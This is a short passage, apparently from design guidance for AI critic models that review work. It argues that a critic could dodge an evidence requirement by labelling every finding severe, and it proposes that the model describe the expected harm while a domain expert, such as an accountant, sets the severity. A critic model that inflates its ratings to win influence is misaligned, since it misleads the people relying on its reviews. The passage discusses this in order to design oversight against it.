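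The critic also shouldn't be able to avoid the evidence requirement by calling every finding severe. Models' severity ratings can change from one session to the next, and a lower standard for severe findings would give more influence to a model that exaggerates. The critic should describe the harm it expects, and someone who knows the system should assign the severity. For example, an accountant can judge better than the model whether a wrong project code is a nuisance or makes the company charge the wrong client.
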